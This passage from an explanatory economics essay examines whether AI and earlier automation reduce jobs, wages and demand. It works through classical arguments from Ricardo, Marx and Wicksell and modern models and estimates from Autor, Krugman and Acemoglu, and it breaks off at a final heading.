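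The formula also assumes that every task costs the same fraction to automate, but the last tasks may be the most expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates how much human work AI could replace as developers put more into training it. On a task with 500 categories, the share rose from 35 percent with small-scale training to 75 percent with medium-scale training. Further effort then gained much less, as the effect of 1 percent more training steps fell from 0.54 percent to 0.11 percent. A firm may therefore find it cheaper to leave some work to people, and its industry would stay in the middle rows of the table as long as it did.

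Wages would not stay fixed either. Once people do only 1 percent of the work, as in the fourth row, their pay is about 9 percent of the product's cost. If few people could do the remaining tasks and employers had to compete for them, employers could double their pay and raise the price by only about 9 percent. But if many people could do those tasks, competition for the jobs might push pay down.

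This analysis covers one industry and assumes the rest of the economy stays the same. People who leave the chair workshops may find jobs elsewhere, and their lost wages are too small a part of total spending to affect the demand for chairs. If most industries automated at once, the people losing wages would be a large share of chair buyers, and demand for chairs could fall even as chairs became cheaper.

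## Where the saved money goes and whether demand holds up

If chair buyers spend their savings on restaurant meals, the new jobs are in restaurants, and a study of the chair industry will miss them. It will also miss the restaurant jobs lost when dismissed chair-makers stop eating out. Whether automation reduces total employment therefore depends on spending across the whole economy.

### Jobs gained in other industries

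Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, studied these effects in 28 industries across 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. They had no direct measure of automation, so they used growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. A slump can lower an industry's measured productivity and its employment together, so they measured each industry's progress by productivity growth in the same industry in the other countries. They then estimated how that progress affected jobs in the industry itself, in the industries that supply it or buy from it, and in the whole economy through higher national income.

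| Where productivity growth changed employment | Effect on total employment, percent a year |
|---|---|
| In the industries that became more productive | −0.22 |
| In industries that buy from them | +0.35 |
| In industries that sell to them | +0.05 |
| Across the economy, through higher national income | +0.30 |
| Net effect | +0.48 |

Over the 37 years, the losses inside the more productive industries added up to about 8 percent of employment, but the net effect was a gain of about 18 percent. The largest gains were in the industries that buy from them. Telecommunications, wholesale trade, finance and transport, for instance, supply many service industries, which employ a lot of people. Higher national income added almost as much. When the rest of a country's economy grew by 1 percent, an industry's employment typically grew by about 0.6 percent.

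That 0.6 percent comes from decades when almost every industry needed more people to expand, so it may be lower where machines do most of the work. Total factor productivity also rises for reasons other than automation, so these figures can't show whether robots or AI affect jobs differently from earlier technology.

Labour's share of income did not recover in the same way. Autor and Salomons estimate that productivity growth reduced it by about 10 percent over the period, or 6 percentage points from an average of 67 percent, and other industries made up none of the loss. Later work was also less encouraging about jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reports that in 2024 Autor, Salomons and two colleagues found that displacement had intensified over four decades and that new kinds of work had not always kept pace.

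### When dismissed workers stop buying

A falling labour share matters for demand because wage-earners usually spend a larger share of their income than owners do. Economists were already worrying about lost customers by 1815, when Simonde de Sismondi discussed the stocking frame in *Political Economy*. The frame let one person do the work of a hundred, and he thought it had been a benefit only because new countries and poorer people were starting to wear stockings. He thought a second hundredfold improvement would be "a national misfortune", because the number of customers could hardly grow.

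In another of Sismondi's examples, 1,200 workers, including those who build and repair the machines, end up living on the sum that had supported 100,000. "All the ruined workmen were consumers", he writes in *Political Economy*, but the manufacturer who dismisses them asks only whether a machine will let him undersell his rivals. After studying England, Sismondi wrote that he had seen "production increasing, whilst enjoyments were diminishing", a passage the Marxist economist Rosa Luxemburg later quoted.

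Malthus thought that demand depended on how a country divided its income. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1820), he accepted that saving labour could make a country richer if people bought the extra goods, but he doubted that a few very rich people would buy enough of them. He thought thirty or forty landowners with £1,000 to £5,000 a year each would buy far more bread, meat and manufactures than one with £100,000, who would not replace his carriages every two months just because he could. Ricardo wrote more than 300 notes in reply to the book, published in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo, Vol. 2 Notes on Malthus*.

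Marx argued that machinery could put people out of work even in industries that had not installed any, because dismissed workers buy less. In his example, a carpet factory dismisses 50 workers who each earned £30 a year. They had spent their combined £1,500 on necessities, and dismissal turns them "from buyers into non-buyers". Unless somebody else buys those goods, their prices fall, and the people who make them lose wages or jobs as well.

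John Maynard Keynes gave the objection its modern form in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) by separating the decision to save from the decision to invest. Suppose an economy has an income of £100. Households save £15, and firms borrow it to build factories. Automation then moves income from workers to owners, who save more of it, so households as a whole try to save a fifth of their income, or £20. If firms still want to invest only £15, £5 of goods go unsold. Firms cut production and lay off workers, incomes fall, and households save less. Income stops falling at £75, where a fifth of it equals the £15 that firms invest, so the £5 gap in spending has reduced income by £25.

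### Whether other spending fills the gap

The traditional reply is Say's law. People produce goods for sale because they want to buy other goods, so extra production also creates the income to buy it. On this view, a country can make too many chairs but not too much of everything. Ricardo gave the example of a farmer who grows 100 quarters of corn and pays 50 of them to labourers. The farmer improves the land, grows 120 and pays 55, while the hatter, the clothier and the shoemaker make similar gains. Labour's share falls from 50 to 46 percent, but workers and owners both have more to spend, and there are more goods for them to buy.

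Saving need not reduce demand either. James Mill, in *Elements of Political Economy*, described a cloth manufacturer who divides his capital between wages, machinery and raw material. Money that an owner saves and invests this way is still spent.

Economists used much the same reasoning in February 2026 against *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a widely read essay by James Van Geelen of the analysis firm Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah. The essay imagined that AI would be, in the words of Brady (2026), "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". It used "Ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) replied that such output cannot exist, because every dollar of output is a dollar of somebody's income. If labour's share fell from 56 to 46 percent, the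 difference would go to owners, whose spending and saving would keep it in circulation.

This accounting is correct, but it can't show that a slump won't happen, because in the Keynesian example output equals income at £75 just as it did at £100. Ricardo himself agreed with Malthus that a faulty distribution could hold a country back. He thought the best protection was to let people make what they liked and exchange it, since their power to buy depended on choosing well what to produce. But a worker who has only labour to sell may have no good choice when a machine does the same work for less.

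Prices may also slow automation. The trading firm Citadel Securities argues that very rapid automation would raise the price of compute until people were cheaper for some tasks (reported in Fortune, 2026). So far this effect has been weak, because each chip's output has grown faster than the price of renting it.

When people try to save more than firms want to invest, a central bank can cut interest rates to encourage borrowing. If rates are already close to zero, the government can spend more or send people money. In the Keynesian example, £5 of government borrowing and spending would keep income at £100. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) calls rate cuts necessary but insufficient when AI displaces workers, because they can help prevent a credit crunch but can't restore the labour share or create new tasks.

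### The AI Layoff Trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competition stops firms from holding back on mass layoffs, even when every firm can see that the layoffs threaten its sales. Their model has several identical firms selling the same product. People do all the tasks at first, and each firm chooses what fraction to give to AI. The following example has seven firms with 100 workers each and uses proportions from the paper, converted into pounds.

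1. A person costs £10 per task and AI costs £3, so automating a task saves £7.
2. Fitting AI into the business gets harder as automation proceeds. It costs almost nothing for the first task and £10 for the last.
3. A dismissed worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, and so is £7 worse off. Workers spend half their income on the industry's product, so the industry loses £3.50 in sales.
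4. The seven firms share that loss equally. The firm that automated the task loses 50p, and its six rivals lose £3 between them.

Each firm automates until fitting in the next task costs £6.50, which happens when AI does 65 percent of the work. A single owner of all seven firms would count the full £3.50 and stop at 35 percent. The table shows one firm's results when all seven make the same choice.

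| Tasks that AI does | Income of the original 100 workers | Sales lost | Costs saved, after fitting in AI | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £1,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 35% | £755 | £123 | £184 | +£61 |
| 65% | £545 | £228 | £244 | +£16 |

Workers and owners are both worse off at 65 percent than at 35 percent, but no firm can fix this alone. If one firm stays at 35 percent while the other six go to 65, its profit falls by £29, because it still loses the custom of its rivals' dismissed workers and saves less on costs. Automating 65 percent is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement to automate less would not last. More competition makes the problem worse. With very many firms, each would automate 70 percent, and the gain in profit would disappear.

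Falling wages make AI less attractive but don't solve the problem. If the wage falls to £6, automating a task saves only £3 and costs the industry £2.10 in sales. But each firm still bears only a seventh of that loss, so it automates 27 percent of tasks, where a single owner facing the same wage would automate 9 percent. Firms stop automating only when the wage has fallen to about £3.16, barely more than the cost of AI, at which point people keep their jobs but can buy very little.

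Spending by owners reduces excess automation less than Say's law might suggest. The basic model assumes that owners buy none of the industry's product. If they spent half their profits on it, each firm would still automate 61 percent of tasks. The excess would disappear if one owner controlled the whole industry, if all seven firms signed an enforceable agreement, or if dismissed workers recovered all their lost income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task equal to the harm it does to rivals, which is £3 here. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change how much firms automate, because neither affects the gain from automating one more task.

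The model covers a single industry, so it is a limited guide to the whole economy. This industry loses the money that owners spend on other products, but other industries receive it and may hire people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect a model with many industries to show a larger problem, since layoffs in one would reduce sales in the rest. For the years up to 2007, however, Autor and Salomons found that gains elsewhere outweighed the losses.

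The basic model also keeps output fixed, so the price falls only because customers have less money, and the model leaves out the cheaper, more plentiful goods that the price-compensation mechanism depends on. In an extended version, AI produces more per task than a person does. Firms then automate even more to win one another's customers, but each pound also buys more, so the money figures understate what people can consume. The clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits across an industry during mass layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say this would require faster and wider displacement than had occurred by early 2026.

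### Enough demand but little work

A shortage of demand leaves both machines and people idle, and extra spending can put both back to work. But even when demand is strong enough that firms sell everything they make and run their machines at full capacity, many people may have no job.

The share of spending that pays for human work determines how much a government or central bank can add to wages by raising spending. If 60p of every pound pays for human work, £25 of extra spending adds £15 to wages. If machines do so much that only 5p pays for human work, the same £25 adds £1.25.

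Cook (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*. She said that in a productivity boom, a rise in unemployment may not mean that the economy has spare capacity, so the usual ways of raising demand might not reduce unemployment without adding to inflation. There was no shortage of demand when she spoke, partly because companies were investing heavily in data centres and chips.

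Those investments show how spending can continue when few people earn wages. A data-centre owner buys chips, the chip-maker buys robots for its factory, and the robot-maker rents computing power from the data centre. The owners of all three spend their profits on machine-made goods. Every sale is income for somebody, as Say's law requires, but very little of that income is wages if machines do the work at each stage.

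Ricardo imagined a case in which consumption creates no employment. If a friend in Portugal gave him a cask of port worth a thousand days' labour, the country would be richer by that amount. But if he drank the wine with his family, "not one additional man would be employed".

Owners can also spend their money on hiring people. Malthus expected a landowner with £100,000 a year to keep more servants once his house was fully furnished. Marx found 1,208,648 servants in the 1861 census of England and Wales, about 200 more than the number of workers in textile factories and mines combined. Machinery had made the owners richer, and they spent part of the gain on work that machines could not yet do.

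## Ricardo, Marx and the capital that employs workers

Owners can invest the profits they don't spend. Early nineteenth-century economists thought employment depended on investment, because employers had to pay workers for months before they could sell what the workers made. The money and food employers held for this, which later economists called the wages fund, limited how many people they could hire. If a machine left the fund as large as before, the workers it displaced could expect new jobs. Ricardo and Marx both came to think that a machine could shrink the fund.

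### Ricardo's change of mind

Until about 1820, Ricardo believed that labour-saving machines helped everyone, apart from the trouble of moving between jobs. Landlords and capitalists would have the same income while goods became cheaper. So would workers, since he expected the same capital to employ them again, as in his stocking example. Paul Krugman recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026) that Ricardo, speaking before Parliament in 1819, dismissed fears about machinery.

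In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles* and withdrew what he had said about machinery's effect on workers. Marx, in *Theories of Surplus Value*, credits an earlier work by John Barton with prompting the change. Ricardo himself traced his mistake to assuming that anything that increased a country's net produce would also increase its gross produce. The gross produce is everything the country makes in a year, and the net produce is what remains for landlords and capitalists after wages. Employers care only about the net produce, but the number of people a country can feed and employ depends on the gross produce.

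Ricardo's example is a capitalist who farms and also manufactures necessities, with a capital of £20,000. Buildings and tools account for £7,000, and the other £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers produce necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000, or 10 percent of the capital. One year, half the workers build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce £7,500 of necessities. The capitalist now has £22,000 in buildings, tools, machine and necessities, and takes his usual £2,000 profit out of the necessities. His capital is still £20,000, but he can pay wages only out of the remaining £5,500 of necessities.

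| | Before the machine | While half the workers build it | Every year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The wages fund has shrunk by 58 percent. With the machine's help, the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 a year to replace their wages and leave the profit. The capitalist is no worse off, although the country has less to eat and most of the workers have lost their jobs.

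It isn't obvious why the capitalist would buy the machine, since his profit is the same. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, reconstructed the example and found that it works in an economy that isn't growing, if the machine suits only land better than the poorest in use. The capitalist buys it expecting extra profit, but landlords then take the gain as higher rent. Landlords could restore the lost jobs by spending that rent on handmade goods. But to re-employ the workers, who had earned £7,500 in total, they would need at least £8,250 of extra rent, because the capitalists who produce those goods also take a 10 percent profit.

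Nassau Senior, an English economist, retold the example in his 1830 *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, counting people instead of pounds. Twenty workers produce a year's wages for 26 people, and the other six make goods for the capitalist. Ten of the twenty then spend a year building a machine that, with seven people to run and repair it, produces wages for only 13. Senior argued that the harm came from the labour used to build the machine, not from the machine's productivity. If it had produced wages for 30, the wage fund would have grown. If the capitalist had used the people who made his luxuries to build it, the workers' supplies would never have fallen.

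Senior didn't believe that inanimate machinery had ever reduced a country's annual output. British production of cotton cloth for the home market, for instance, had risen from an average of 227 million yards a year in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28. This counts against Ricardo's example as a description of the industrial revolution, although Ricardo had set out to prove only that machinery could reduce output.

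### Ricardo's reassurances

Ricardo didn't want governments to discourage machinery. He had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but in practice inventions arrive gradually and mostly affect how owners invest new savings rather than existing capital. Cheaper goods also make it easier to save. A capitalist whose £2,000 now buys more can live as before and invest the difference, and the new capital will employ people. Ricardo expected these savings to soon make up for what the machine had taken from the wages fund.

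How soon total wages recover depends on how much of the new capital pays wages. In Ricardo's example, wages take 65 percent of the capital before the machine is introduced and 27.5 percent afterwards. At the lower share, the capital has to grow from £20,000 to about £47,000 before wages return to £13,000. If the capitalist still earns 10 percent and invests half his profits, that takes almost 18 years. Ricardo also expected the share to keep falling. As population grew, food would become more expensive and push up wages, giving employers more reason to choose machines. The demand for labour would therefore grow more slowly than capital.

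Ricardo's last argument was that a country that rejected machines would drive its capital abroad, where it would employ none of the country's workers. Capital that stayed at home would always employ somebody, he thought, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men" and cannot be built without them. He mentioned this almost in passing, as a plain fact, but both his warning about capital abroad and his hopes for new savings depend on it.

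### Marx's carpet factory

Marx denied that there was any fund set aside to employ displaced workers. In his example, a carpet factory spends £6,000 a year, half on raw materials and half on 100 workers at £30 each. The owner replaces 50 of them with machinery that costs £1,500, the same as their annual wages. His capital is still £6,000 and all of it is in use, but only £1,500 now goes on wages. If the machinery had cost £1,000, he would have £500 left, enough to employ about 16 of the 50 at their old pay. But a new business would also need materials and equipment, so it would employ fewer. If it spent about a quarter of the £500 on wages, the same share as in the mechanised factory, it would employ four people.

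The £1,500 employs some people to build the machinery, which a defender of compensation theory could cite in reply. Marx argued that it can't employ 50 people at the same wage, because the machinery's price also covers materials and the machine-maker's profit. Ricardo had made the same point earlier in the *Principles*, with the example of a machine that cost £5,000, the annual wages of 100 men. It might be the work of only 85 men, with the other £750 going to its maker as profit.

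Machinery also lasts for years. Suppose 40 people spend a year building the carpet machinery and it runs for ten years. One factory then gives them work one year in ten, an average of four jobs in place of the 50 lost. To keep all 40 in work, ten factories would have to install the machinery in turn, and together they would dismiss 500 people. Miners and smelters get some work too, but all this labour has to cost less than the labour it saves, as with Marx's power looms. Machine-making could therefore replace all the lost jobs only if it paid much lower wages, or if people bought far more carpets.

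Marx's figures describe the year in which the owner buys the machinery. If it lasts ten years, replacing it costs £150 a year, against £1,500 for the workers. Once competition has lowered the price, carpet buyers save about £1,350 a year, leaving profit aside. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, Marx accepted that buyers could spend or invest such savings, and he distinguished them from the capital the factory owner had spent on the machinery. But he doubted that this spending and investment would employ even the young people who would otherwise have entered the old trade that year, let alone the dismissed workers.

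Marx conceded that other trades had grown considerably. Coal and metal mines had hired enormous numbers of people as factories spread, and shipping, the luxury trades and the building of docks, canals and bridges had also grown. Entirely new industries had appeared, though Marx thought them small. By his count, gas, telegraphy, photography, steam navigation and railways together employed 94,145 people in England and Wales in 1861, little more than 1 percent of the roughly eight million people of working age with an occupation. The mills' demand for raw cotton also created work that was forced on enslaved people in the United States and did not compensate displaced workers. The number of people enslaved there rose from 697,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1861.

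Marx's main disagreement with Ricardo was about output. Marx read Ricardo as arguing that machinery harmed workers only when it reduced the gross produce. Marx thought this happened mainly in large-scale farming. In industry, he argued, a country could produce much more while paying out less in wages. He pointed out that British production and exports of cotton cloth grew enormously while the hand-loom weavers were slowly starving.

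### Wicksell, Samuelson and the wage

Knut Wicksell, a Swedish economist who took up the question about a century after Ricardo, thought Ricardo had ended his analysis too early. Wicksell argued that displaced workers would compete for jobs and push wages down. Older methods that need more labour would then become profitable again, and employers would hire until everyone had work. With everyone employed, he concluded, a machine worth installing could not reduce total output.

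Suppose ten farms each employ ten people and grow 100 sacks of corn a year, and each worker earns five sacks. A farm could use six more people, but each would add only three sacks, so no farmer hires them at a wage of five. Then a machine that costs almost nothing lets four people grow 90 sacks on a farm. The harvest is smaller, but the farmer keeps 70 sacks after wages instead of 50. If every farmer adopted the machine and the wage stayed at five sacks, 60 people would lose their jobs and total output would fall from 1,000 sacks to 900, which is the result Ricardo described.

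In Wicksell's version, the 60 people offer to work for less. Once the wage is below three sacks, a farmer without the machine gains by hiring six extra people. The wage settles at about 2.3 sacks, where farms with and without the machine are equally profitable. Five farms then use the machine, and the other five employ 16 people each by the old method.

| | Before the machine | If the wage can fall | If the wage cannot stay below five sacks |
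|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Wage, in sacks | 5 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Total output | 1,000 | 1,040 | 900 |
| Total wages | 500 | 233 | 200 |
| Left for owners | 500 | 807 | 700 |

Everyone has a job again and output has risen, but the wage has more than halved. Owners have gained 307 sacks and workers have lost 267, so the owners could compensate the workers in full and still be 40 sacks better off, but nothing in the market requires them to. *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change* (Humphrey 2004) describes innovation in Wicksell's model as benefiting everyone only if it is accompanied by profit-sharing schemes.

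The American economist Paul Samuelson defended Ricardo with an example involving robots. His *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988) relied on Ricardo's assumption that the number of workers adjusts until wages are just enough to live on. If that minimum is five sacks, people can't survive on 2.3, so the population shrinks until only 40 workers are left, the wage is back at five sacks and every farm uses the machine. Owners receive more than before the invention, but total output is lower, even though every remaining worker has a job. Wicksell had thought this outcome impossible in an efficient economy.

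In *La Falacia Clásica Clásica* (1994), Samuelson rejected the claim in Ricardo's chapter that machines do harm because they turn wages into lasting equipment. A new way of growing the same corn on the same land with fewer people can lower wages just as much without any equipment, and a machine that saves land instead of labour may raise wages. Samuelson also suspected wishful thinking in Ricardo's belief that a series of inventions, each harmful on its own, would be beneficial together.

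The dispute is mostly about wages, although its participants often argued about jobs or output. Wicksell was right that a labour-saving machine need not cause lasting unemployment if wages can fall far enough. Ricardo was right that it can greatly harm workers, and Samuelson was right that it can reduce output when there is a floor under wages. In a rich country today, that floor is more likely to be set by a minimum wage or unemployment benefit than by starvation, so the 60 people in the last column would be alive but out of work, and output would still be 900 sacks. The middle column supports Marx, since output is highest where the wage is lowest.

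Wicksell's adjustment may fail even if wages have no floor. *Technical Change, Effective Demand and Employment* draws on a later critique of the theory of capital to argue that markets don't always restore full employment after machines displace workers. One difficulty is that the price of a machine depends on wages, so lower wages don't always lead firms to choose methods that use more labour.

Machines can lower wages, but Samuelson noted that real wages had risen alongside technical change since 1750. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* attributes such gains to new tasks and to extra hiring in industries that complement the automated ones, and argues that automation without either would not have raised wages.

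### Data centres and other investment

Krugman revived Ricardo's argument in October 2026. *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026) argues that investment in AI is coming at the expense of almost every other kind, especially housing and manufacturing. A given amount of capital employs far more people in a factory, an office building or a warehouse than in a data centre, so the shift reduces the demand for labour. The capital is still in use, as in Marx's carpet factory, but in a form that employs very few people.

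Krugman (2026) gave the figures a week earlier in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, where he acknowledges his debt to Ricardo. A typical large campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The United States has about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere. Krugman cites an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School that the largest cloud companies will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres through 2032. By Krugman's rough calculation, that capital will employ ten million fewer people than it would have in other uses.

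He expects wages to grow more slowly, and perhaps to fall in real terms, but he doesn't expect ten million people to be unemployed. His reason is the one that worried Ricardo: less capital will be available to employ the same number of people. As in Wicksell's account, their competition for jobs holds down wages instead of leaving them out of work.

The calculation uses average capital per worker, which may not apply to the investment that data centres displace. A new factory employs people for decades, but a new house employs hardly anyone once it is built. If much of the money would have gone into housing, the long-run job loss is smaller than ten million.

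It also matters how much other investment AI displaces. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, shows that spending on information technology and software has risen as a share of American GDP since the start of 2023, while all other business investment has fallen. He thinks the fall is mainly due to heavy borrowing for AI, which has driven up interest rates. Other investment rose during the technology boom of the 1990s, largely because foreigners financed the boom, and he sees no similar inflow of foreign money now.

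In August 2026, economists at Goldman Sachs found a much smaller effect. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports their estimate that AI investment of about $600 billion for the year had raised corporate borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points, which might reduce other investment by $10 billion. At $700,000 a job, that $10 billion would have supported about 14,000 jobs, compared with about 860,000 if all $600 billion had come out of other investment. The $10 billion leaves out the effect of data centres drawing builders and equipment away from other projects, which the Goldman economists also found, and the estimate predates the higher interest rates that Krugman describes. The two estimates are so far apart that nobody can say with confidence how many jobs have been lost to the shift.

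Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, found that the growth in capital spending by listed American companies came entirely from the largest firms that were optimistic about AI. That fits Krugman's account, but it would also fit if other firms had little reason to invest.

Krugman's argument applies only when the economy is close to full employment, as he says himself. If workers and money would otherwise be idle, a data centre takes nothing from other projects. Van Nieuwerburgh, whose cost figures Krugman uses, told Columbia Business School, "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers." If he is right, some of the money spent on AI has added to total investment and supported jobs that would not otherwise exist.

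Building data centres employs people for a while. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) responds to Krugman's argument that the boom creates few jobs. He shows that American construction employment has grown since late 2022, in number and as a share of the workforce, with the largest gains in the trades that data centres need. Construction workers' real wages have risen too. The local benefits also seem to outlast the building work. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found persistent gains in employment and in the number of businesses in places that get a data centre. But because it compares places, it can't detect factories that companies never built because borrowing had become too expensive everywhere.

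### When machines build and run the machines

An $8.2 billion data centre already needs only about 100 staff to run it, or one person for every $82 million of capital. Making one still takes electricians, builders and chip-factory workers. Ricardo's premise that capital needs labour therefore still holds for making data centres but barely holds for running them.

Machine-making was never likely to replace all the lost jobs, for the reasons Marx gave, but it did employ people. Marx had already noticed that machines were taking over the making of machines. If robots build the data centres, the chip factories and the robots themselves, an investment boom will no longer bring a surge in construction jobs, and it could raise wages only through tasks that still need people.

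Saving would lose its effect in the same way. Ricardo's capitalist needed almost 18 years of reinvested profits to bring wages back to £13,000 when 27.5 percent of his capital went to wages. If the share were 1 percent, his capital would have to grow 65-fold, to £1.3 million, which would take about 86 years at the same rate of saving. If the share were zero, no amount of saving would restore wages, because he would invest all his profits in machines built by other machines.

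Lower wages, which Wicksell relied on, could still bring people back into work, because an employer will hire anyone who costs less than the machine. In the farm example, this happened at a wage of 2.3 sacks, because the machine still needed four people and produced a smaller harvest than the old method. If a machine could grow the full 118 sacks of a 16-worker farm by itself, at almost no cost, those 16 people would have nothing to add at any wage.

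Ricardo also warned workers about capital moving abroad. He told them that a machine at home was better for them than one in another country, because somebody nearby would have to work it. If nobody has to, keeping the machine at home brings workers no wages, and its location matters to them only if they own part of it or can tax it.

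## How modern models treat automation, wages and new tasks

Ricardo and Marx asked what happens to the capital that employs workers. Economists now more often start with the tasks in a job and ask whether a person or a machine does each one more cheaply. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses such a model to distinguish the ways technology can reduce or raise the demand for labour.

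### Who does each task

The two hours of work that go into a chair might consist of four half-hour tasks. At £10 an hour, a person costs £5 per task. The workshop can also hire machines, which are good at some tasks and bad at others.

| Task | Cost if a person does it | Cost if a machine does it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | £5 | £1 |
| Varnishing | £5 | £4 |
| Joining | £5 | £8 |
| Dealing with customers | £5 | £40 |

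The owner gives each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, so machines do the cutting and varnishing. A chair now costs £15 to make instead of £20 and takes one hour of human work instead of two. The lost hour is the displacement effect. If competition makes the owner pass the £5 saving on to buyers, there is more demand for people to join chairs, serve customers and make other goods. This extra demand is the productivity effect.

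The cutting and varnishing machines displace the same amount of work, but the cutting machine saves £4 a chair and the varnishing machine only £1. If the workshop automated just one of these tasks, it would have to sell a third more chairs to keep everyone employed. A lower price would help, but the cutting machine would reduce it by 20 percent and the varnishing machine by only 5 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like the varnishing machine "so-so" technologies. They are just good enough to replace people but save too little to create much demand, so they can harm workers more than much better machines do.

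Whether a person or a machine does a task also depends on wages and the price of machines. If the wage fell to £7 an hour, varnishing by hand would cost £3.50, and the owner would give the task back to a person. The same would happen if the varnishing machine became 30 percent more expensive to hire.

Most of the classical compensation routes have a place in this model. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz match its three counterweights to displacement with older ideas, equating the productivity effect with lower prices, capital accumulation with the investment of extra profits, and new tasks with new products and industries. Lower wages work through the choice between person and machine, as in the varnishing example. Jobs in building machines usually have no separate place, because most models allow capital to increase without describing who makes it.

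### Labour's share and total pay

Total pay equals the labour share multiplied by output. In an economy that produces £100 of goods and has a labour share of 60 percent, total pay is £60. If automation lowers the share to 54 percent, output has to rise 11 percent, to £111, before total pay is £60 again.

The direct saving is usually much smaller than that. Suppose machines take over tasks that made up 6 percent of all costs and do them 30 percent more cheaply. The saving is 30 percent of 6 percent, or 1.8 percent of costs, so output rises to only about £102. Total pay falls to £55. Owners gain £7, of which £5 comes from workers and only £2 from the saving.

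Investment can close the gap over time. Owners now earn £47 on machines and buildings that used to earn them £40. This return is about 17 percent higher, which gives them a reason to build more. As they do, output grows, and the tasks that still need people become more valuable because each person has more capital to work with. The return on capital falls as capital becomes more plentiful. If it falls all the way to its old level, the whole benefit of the cheaper method goes to wages.

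| | Output | Labour share | Total pay | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | £100 | 60% | £60 | £40 |
| Just after | £102 | 54% | £55 | £47 |
| When pay has recovered | £111 | 54% | £60 | £51 |
| When the return on capital is back to normal | £115 | 54% | £62 | £53 |

By the last row, owners have about a third more capital than they started with. The table holds the labour share at 54 percent while they accumulate this capital. If capital and labour are gross complements, the extra capital raises the labour share again, so less growth is needed. If they are gross substitutes, the extra capital lowers the share further.

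How far wages recover therefore depends on how much capital people are willing to supply. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate that when labour's share of income starts at 60 percent, each 1 percent rise in the price of using capital lowers wages by about two-thirds of a percent. In one of their scenarios for 2030, AI raises wages by 1.9 percent, compared with 5.5 percent if unlimited capital were available at the old return.

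### When average wages cannot fall

Caselli and Manning (2017) prove in *Robot Arithmetic* that automation cannot lower the average wage if the interest rate doesn't change, firms compete, and doubling every input doubles output, which means that no input other than labour is scarce. They also assume that people will work for any wage above zero, so everyone who wants a job has one.

An example with a single product that people can either eat or use as capital shows why. Suppose land is free, and growing 100 sacks of corn takes 50 days' work and 50 sacks of seed. The farmer borrows the seed at 10 percent interest for the season. After repaying 55 sacks, the farmer has 45 left for wages, so competition sets the wage at 0.9 sacks a day.

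Now suppose somebody invents a method that needs only 30 days' work but 60 sacks of capital. The wage can't stay below its old level of 0.9 sacks a day. At 0.8, a farmer using the old method would pay 40 sacks in wages and 55 to the lender, and keep a profit of five, so farmers would compete for workers until the wage was back to at least 0.9. It rises further because the new method is still profitable at that wage. A farmer using it pays 27 sacks in wages and 66 to the lender, which leaves a profit of seven, and farmers compete for workers until that profit is gone. The wage ends up at 1.13 sacks, 26 percent higher than before, even though labour's share of the harvest has fallen from 45 to 34 percent.

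*An old result on automation and wages* (Digitopoly, 2019) points out that the American economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon published the same result in 1965. Simon used an equation like the one behind the corn example, in which wages and the cost of capital add up to the price of the product.

Caselli and Manning extended the result to an economy with many products and many kinds of worker. In their model, the average real wage rises as long as investment goods, such as machines and buildings, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data show them becoming cheaper. Even if they became more expensive, at least one kind of worker would gain. And if people could move freely between occupations, so that pay gaps between occupations stayed the same, every kind of worker would gain.

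But average pay can rise while some workers lose heavily. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. The first, which includes customer service staff and routine programmers, does work that AI can do. The second, which includes machine-learning engineers, is needed to build AI. The third, which includes doctors and teachers, does neither. As AI improves, the first group's pay falls in absolute terms, because employers won't pay these workers more than it would cost to replace them with AI. Doctors' and teachers' pay keeps pace with output, and the engineers' pay grows faster. As long as AI developers compete, all income in the model goes to workers, because people build the AI and there are no owners of other capital. Total pay therefore rises with output, even though the first group's pay falls.

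### What can break the result

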